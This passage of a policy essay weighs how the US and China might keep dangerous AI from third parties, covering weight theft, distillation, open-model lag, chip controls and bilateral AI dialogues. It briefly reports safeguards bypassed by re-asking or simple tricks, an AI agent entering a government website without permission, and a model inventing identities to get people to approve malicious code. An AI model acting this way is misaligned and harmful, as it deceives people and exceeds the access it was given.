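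Most of these methods are for treaties that limit the parties' own AI. An agreement about third parties could work with less verification. Each government would mainly need to know that the other was controlling its chip exports and not letting its companies publish dangerous models.

### Weights: a theft that leaves nothing missing

Suppose a model has one trillion weights and stores each in one byte. The whole model is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network connection carrying one billion bits per second could transmit it in about 2.2 hours.

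If someone takes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store of 250, a careful inspector can find the shortfall by measuring what is left. Checking that a laboratory still has all of an AI model's files would not reveal that someone had stolen a copy, because copying leaves the originals intact. The thief can then make a thousand more copies for almost nothing.

A laboratory can still limit how fast data leaves the computers that store its weights. At one million bits per second, copying the weights out would take about 93 days, by which time an open-weight model might be nearly as good. Such a limit suits computers that only store or train a model, but a data centre that answers millions of customers has to send out data much faster. The limit also wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk.

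The thief doesn't need many chips to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the trillion-parameter model. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, one of the strictest proposals, would leave clusters of fewer than 16 H100s unregistered. Controls designed to prevent training may therefore do little to stop someone from running a model that already exists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the research, also notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

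Developers publish the weights of many capable models themselves, so theft may not be the main problem. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two such Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One sometimes refused to help with hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users.

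### Access through a company's servers

Hosted access is the closest counterpart to safeguarded nuclear supply. It is also the only candidate for which nearly all use is already counted, though by the company providing it rather than by a government.

Even when a company restricts access to its model, rivals can use fraudulent accounts to collect the model's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without copying anything, so investigators have to find patterns across many accounts.

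In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made wider accusations in a joint advisory. It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies describe a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. They advise American companies to compare records with each other and to subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers.

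Some of the advisory's dates can't be right. It says that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after that, and R1 had been public since January. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its progress and credits new designs. The columnist She Zongming (2026), on the Chinese news site Ifeng, adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor even though American companies had tightened their defences by then.

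This is fair evidence against the claim that Chinese companies can only copy, but it doesn't show that copying is unimportant. Moonshot might have used answers it had collected earlier, or the new defences might not have worked well. Distillation probably shortens the delay before others catch up, but stopping it would not make the delay permanent.

### Skilled staff

Laboratories compete for a fairly small number of people who know how to train frontier models. Governments can issue or refuse visas, and employers can write strict contracts, but neither owns what these people know. Some proposals would monitor where AI researchers work. A list of names and employers would be easy to compile, but it would not show what the researchers had told other people.

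The scientist who took enrichment know-how to Pakistan showed how much knowledge one person can carry away. An AI researcher could likewise leave with a new training method and use it on chips that someone else already has. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore proposes securing algorithms and data as well as hardware. If this kept improvements from spreading, outsiders would move down the right-hand column of the table above instead of the left-hand one. But researchers publish many improvements, and few would accept nuclear-style secrecy.

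Skilled people may also become less of a bottleneck. The same paper warns that a capable enough model could do restricted research itself, if its owner had unmonitored chips. Anyone who stole the model's weights would then gain some of the expertise too.

With fissile material for comparison, the candidates look like this. The last column is a rough judgement.

| | Who controls it | Can inspectors count it? | How it leaks | How long control might last |
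|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Governments and a few companies | Yes, with some error | Theft, secret plants | Decades |
| Advanced chips | A few manufacturers | New ones yes, old ones partly | Smuggling, resale, cloud rental | Years, while few can make them |
| Large data centres | Their owners | Yes, above about 10 MW | Splitting the work among small sites | About a year for a fixed capability |
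| Model weights | The developer, until release | No | Theft, publication | Until the first leak |
| Server access | The developer | Accounts and requests, yes | Distillation, false identities | Months, until an open model catches up |
| Skilled staff | Nobody | People yes, knowledge no | New jobs, publications | Very short |

### How fast open models catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until a better open model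 comes out. Several earlier open-weight flagship models were between two and six months behind at release.

The delay looks longer for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that covers only cyber skills. In October 2026, the top open-weight model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

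The two studies use different tests and different models, so the difference between three months and six or seven does not prove that hacking skills are harder to copy. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the opposite pattern in the earlier GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 on cyber skills. AISI estimated that recent open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

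How far open models appear to lag may depend more on the choice of test than on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the public tests probably overstate how well open models perform. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true delay longer.

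In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected defenders, which gives a direct measure of how long an AI capability can be withheld. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, arrived within about five months. In that time the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks but never got past Claude's. Anthropic was testing a competitor, but it has little reason to exaggerate how quickly that competitor caught up.

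These abilities have also become cheap to use. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier that did about as well on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Claude cost $12.50. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

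### What an agreement could do

Washington and Beijing could delay the release of dangerous new weights, but only if both took part. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing while American ones carried on, the best model outsiders could download would have been about six months behind the frontier instead of three. If only the Americans had stopped, the gap would have stayed the same, because the best Chinese model would still have been available. Neither government's domestic oversight covers open-weight models well. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly leaves them out, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

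A natural time for shared testing already exists, between when a company starts selling access to a model and when it releases the weights. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). During those 12 days, people could use the model, but Moonshot could still have decided not to release the weights. An agreement could lengthen that period and require tests during it. The student essay published by China Focus suggests testing whether a model can improve itself without human approval, help to design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua, 2026) also calls for joint discussion of evaluation and safety testing.

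Safeguards on published weights are easy to remove, so testers would have to modify the model as an attacker would. Even then, a good result would not prove the model safe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. A result showing that the model fails would be much more informative, and the two governments could agree in advance that any such model stays on its developer's servers.

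Companies could also screen the people who use their most capable models and share warnings about those who try to misuse them. Rivalry makes sharing harder, because the records that might expose a terrorist using false accounts are much the same ones that American companies use to catch Chinese distillers, and they won't want to show Moonshot how they do it. Companies could share suspects' names more easily than the methods used to find them.

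None of this would let the two governments take back what is already public. GLM-5.3 can attack browsers, and no agreement will remove it from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. Some of those people protect computer systems from attack. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach.

The two governments also couldn't promise other countries that nobody was cheating. The IAEA can tell a worried neighbour that a country's declared plutonium is where it should be, but no inspector could say the same about a set of weights. Inspectors' accounting would therefore do little to deter a government that wanted a dangerous model for itself.

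## Do Washington and Beijing fear the same third parties?

Delaying the release of dangerous open-weight models would require both governments to act, and neither will restrain its own companies to stop people it doesn't fear. By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not agreed to keep any AI capability from third parties.

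### From Lima to Beijing

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little change from them, since neither had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine. The commitment also concerned only their own arsenals, so it was closer to the US–Soviet measures against accidental war than to the NPT.

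President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Around the time of the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised the protocol on keeping AI models from non-state actors. His promise is still the clearest American statement that the two countries face a common danger from third parties. But the official American list of results, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention the protocol or anything else about AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods and the reopening of China's market to American beef.

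The same list does name third parties on nuclear weapons. The two leaders agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and confirmed that they want North Korea to give up its own. But a week later, China joined Russia and Iran in blocking a procedural agreement at the NPT review conference. Naming a third party is easier than acting against it, and the two governments had not yet named one on AI.

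Others thought the summit did more for AI than the American list suggests. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the summit with helping to move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The former American officials Chow interviewed favored talks partly because Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Beijing reason to be careful about whom it sends and what they disclose.

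### What the two governments wrote in September

The first round took place in September, inside the two countries' trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said that officials had held it during their eighth round of economic and trade talks. (He was counting only talks under that arrangement, since the two governments had also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.)

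The AI dialogue was easy to start within the trade talks because the officials were already meeting. But this also ties AI to tariffs, and the dialogue could easily stop when the trade talks do. American and Soviet officials discussed proliferation in separate meetings, which helped them continue when other negotiations broke down.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterwards each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both, which compare like this:

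| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | Established | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Keeping AI from third parties | Nothing | Nothing |

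"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government evidently did not feel bound to use it, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also calls the technology AI throughout.

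Apart from the name, the two passages are almost identical, so they don't show that China wants to prevent misuse while the United States only wants to discuss risks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry did report Xi as telling Trump on 24 September that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", in an account that *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026) quotes at length. But that line is in neither version of the agreed results. Either Beijing did not press for it or Washington did not accept it. The White House had not published its own account of the conversation by the next morning.

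Xi's phrase also does not identify who might misuse AI. It could be a terrorist, a careless company or the American government. The English version in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* is "misuse or malicious use", which sounds more like crime. In the same conversation, Xi said the two countries should not "guard against each other", and he was probably thinking of American limits on the chips China can buy.

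Trump's own position was unclear. According to the Chinese account, he told Xi that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. Hours earlier, he had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Two days before that, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

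### What counts as an incident?

The communication channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, and some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Nearly two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The nuclear risk reduction centres were useful on 11 September 2001, in a crisis they were not designed for, because somebody was always on duty.

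Whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about two recent cases depends on the definition. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. In either case, Washington would have been reporting a failure by a leading American company to the country that company is competing with.

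The Chinese side has given some idea of what it wants. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, and Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, republished the account. There had been little time in September, so the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian saw at least three ways forward:

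- **Grading risks.** The two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report.
- **Widening the discussion.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a say.

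Yuyuan Tantian means incidents in which a model escapes or its developers can no longer control it. Bessent has likewise spoken of each side warning the other about serious incidents involving its own models. On this point the two governments seem to fear much the same thing, an accident at a laboratory rather than a terrorist using AI. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents had the same emphasis.

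A channel designed for accidents could still help with third parties. Suppose a criminal gang used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals. Beijing could use the channel to deny responsibility and share what it knew about the gang. Washington would find this easier to believe if the two sides had exchanged accurate warnings before.

### The November round

It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place in November as planned. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met again, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round, in a photo caption, as set for that month.

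Bessent had outlined the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them.

Testing before release is the item most relevant to third parties. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. But exchanging practices would not commit either government to stopping a release, whatever the tests found.

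### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some kind of framework, at least a minimal one, would be good. When an interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, the Danish newspaper B.T. (2026) reports, citing Reuters.

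The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". His remarks appear in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it again concerns the two countries' own forces, and Bessent did not explain how either would check the other's compliance.

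On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi joined Vladimir Putin in promising a dialogue on nuclear proliferation, but they made no comparable promise about the spread of AI.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main unfinished business is a tariff truce and a plan to cut duties on about $30 billion of goods from each side. The Reuters report on their plans mentions no AI item. They could still discuss AI, but they would have to fit it in alongside the trade deal.

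### The evidence against a shared interest

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The new measures also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy, with a licence, was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line".

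These controls are the nearest thing the United States has to a non-proliferation policy for AI, and their main target is China. This seriously weakens the comparison with the NPT, which accepted the Soviet Union as a nuclear-weapon state. Washington would need China as a partner, but China is also one of the countries it most wants to hold back.

Still, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, and Washington and Moscow negotiated the NPT anyway. Chip controls therefore don't make cooperation impossible. But they are a bigger obstacle than CoCom was, because an AI agreement would probably have to count the same chips that the controls restrict. China might reasonably suspect that any system for tracking them was meant to enforce the American embargo.

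Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The Reuters report does not make clear who these attackers were. If they are criminals who have downloaded a Chinese model, Beijing has some reason to worry about them too, but if they work for the Chinese state, Washington's complaint is about China itself. Bessent's remedy of staying ahead would require nothing from Beijing in either case.

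Each side also suspects that warnings about AI are meant to help the other. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI in September, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media described his warnings as a way to give the United States an advantage. Trump called fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. In July China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead.

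Sharing intelligence, as Nye did with France over Pakistan, works only if the recipient trusts it. Much of the public evidence about the dangers of Chinese models comes from the American government and American companies, so Chinese officials have reason to discount it.

### China's open models

Chinese companies publish the weights of the strongest open models, and the September agreement does not seem to have slowed them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than six weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, and there is no sign that Beijing tried to stop it.

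Since 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in China to follow content rules and, in many cases, pass a government security assessment. These rules mostly cover services inside the country. They largely leave out developers that only publish model weights, and do little about what foreigners do with those weights.

Beijing also has good reasons to favour open release. Free models help Chinese companies win users abroad when they lack the chips to serve them all from their own data centres, and they make China a more attractive partner for countries that cannot afford American services. Washington can hardly object in principle, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models. Neither government's list of results from September mentions open-weight models.

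### The evidence for one

Beijing was worried about terrorists using AI before it began talking to the Trump administration about AI. In October 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative called on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. In September 2024 a Chinese government standards committee published a framework warning that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Tsinghua scholars who want to start with non-state actors are therefore close to official policy.

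Bessent's promise of a protocol is the American counterpart to these statements. So officials in both countries have named the same third parties, though in separate documents and at different times. The Gilpatric Committee was in a similar position in 1965, when it guessed that Moscow "probably" shared its interest in preventing proliferation. These statements, like that guess, don't show what either government would give up.

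China's export controls on drug ingredients are better evidence that Beijing will restrain its own companies to stop criminals abroad. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the American statement in September welcomed China's decision to control exports of two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. China was limiting what its companies could sell in order to keep these chemicals from traffickers whose product kills mostly Americans. An agreement on dangerous model weights would require China to restrict its companies in a similar way.

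China had reasons besides concern for the victims to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The chemicals have been part of trade negotiations, and in 2025 Washington cut a tariff in return for Chinese promises to control them. That suggests two rivals can deal with a danger that threatens one much more than the other, provided the one in more danger offers something in return. The chemicals are also easier to control than AI, since customs officers can seize a barrel at a port.

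The two countries' fears should overlap most on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten both. Neither list of results in September mentioned biological weapons. A joint promise to stop models from helping terrorists make a pathogen would restrict Chinese companies less than a broad rule on open weights. It would also be a good test of whether either government means what it says about non-state actors.

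### Today's Multilateral Force

China's open-weight releases are the closest counterpart today to the MLF, which was holding up a US–Soviet treaty in 1965. The two sides again disagree about what the policy does. Beijing presents the releases as sharing technology with countries that would otherwise go without, while some American officials think they give hacking tools to anyone who wants them.

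But the United States also has a policy that Beijing wants it to drop. American chip controls are less like the MLF, because they give nothing to a third party, but they may matter just as much in a negotiation. In principle the two governments could trade one policy for the other. They would probably rank the outcomes something like this, with 1 as the best:

| Outcome | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
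| China limits open releases and the chip controls stay | 1 | 4 |
| Nothing changes | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| China limits open releases and Washington eases the chip controls | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Washington eases the chip controls and open releases continue | 4 | 1 |

A trade is possible only if both governments prefer it to the status quo. Washington does not yet seem to, since it has just tightened the controls and regards its lead as its best defence. Beijing's preference is harder to judge because nobody has publicly made it an offer. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to develop their own chips. If so, letting them buy more H200s would be worth little to Beijing, and Washington would have to offer better chips, which it is least willing to sell.

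Washington would have to offer China less in return if China restricted only models that failed an agreed test, for example by giving real help with a biological weapon. Chinese companies could keep publishing most of their work, and Washington might be able to offer something other than chips, such as lower tariffs.

Neither government has publicly offered to give up its policy. But the MLF had lost most of its support before Washington dropped it, and support for open releases in China could fade too. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI developers, has already kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. If Moonshot and Z.ai also decided they could earn more by selling access, Beijing would give up very little by promising to restrict the most dangerous weights.
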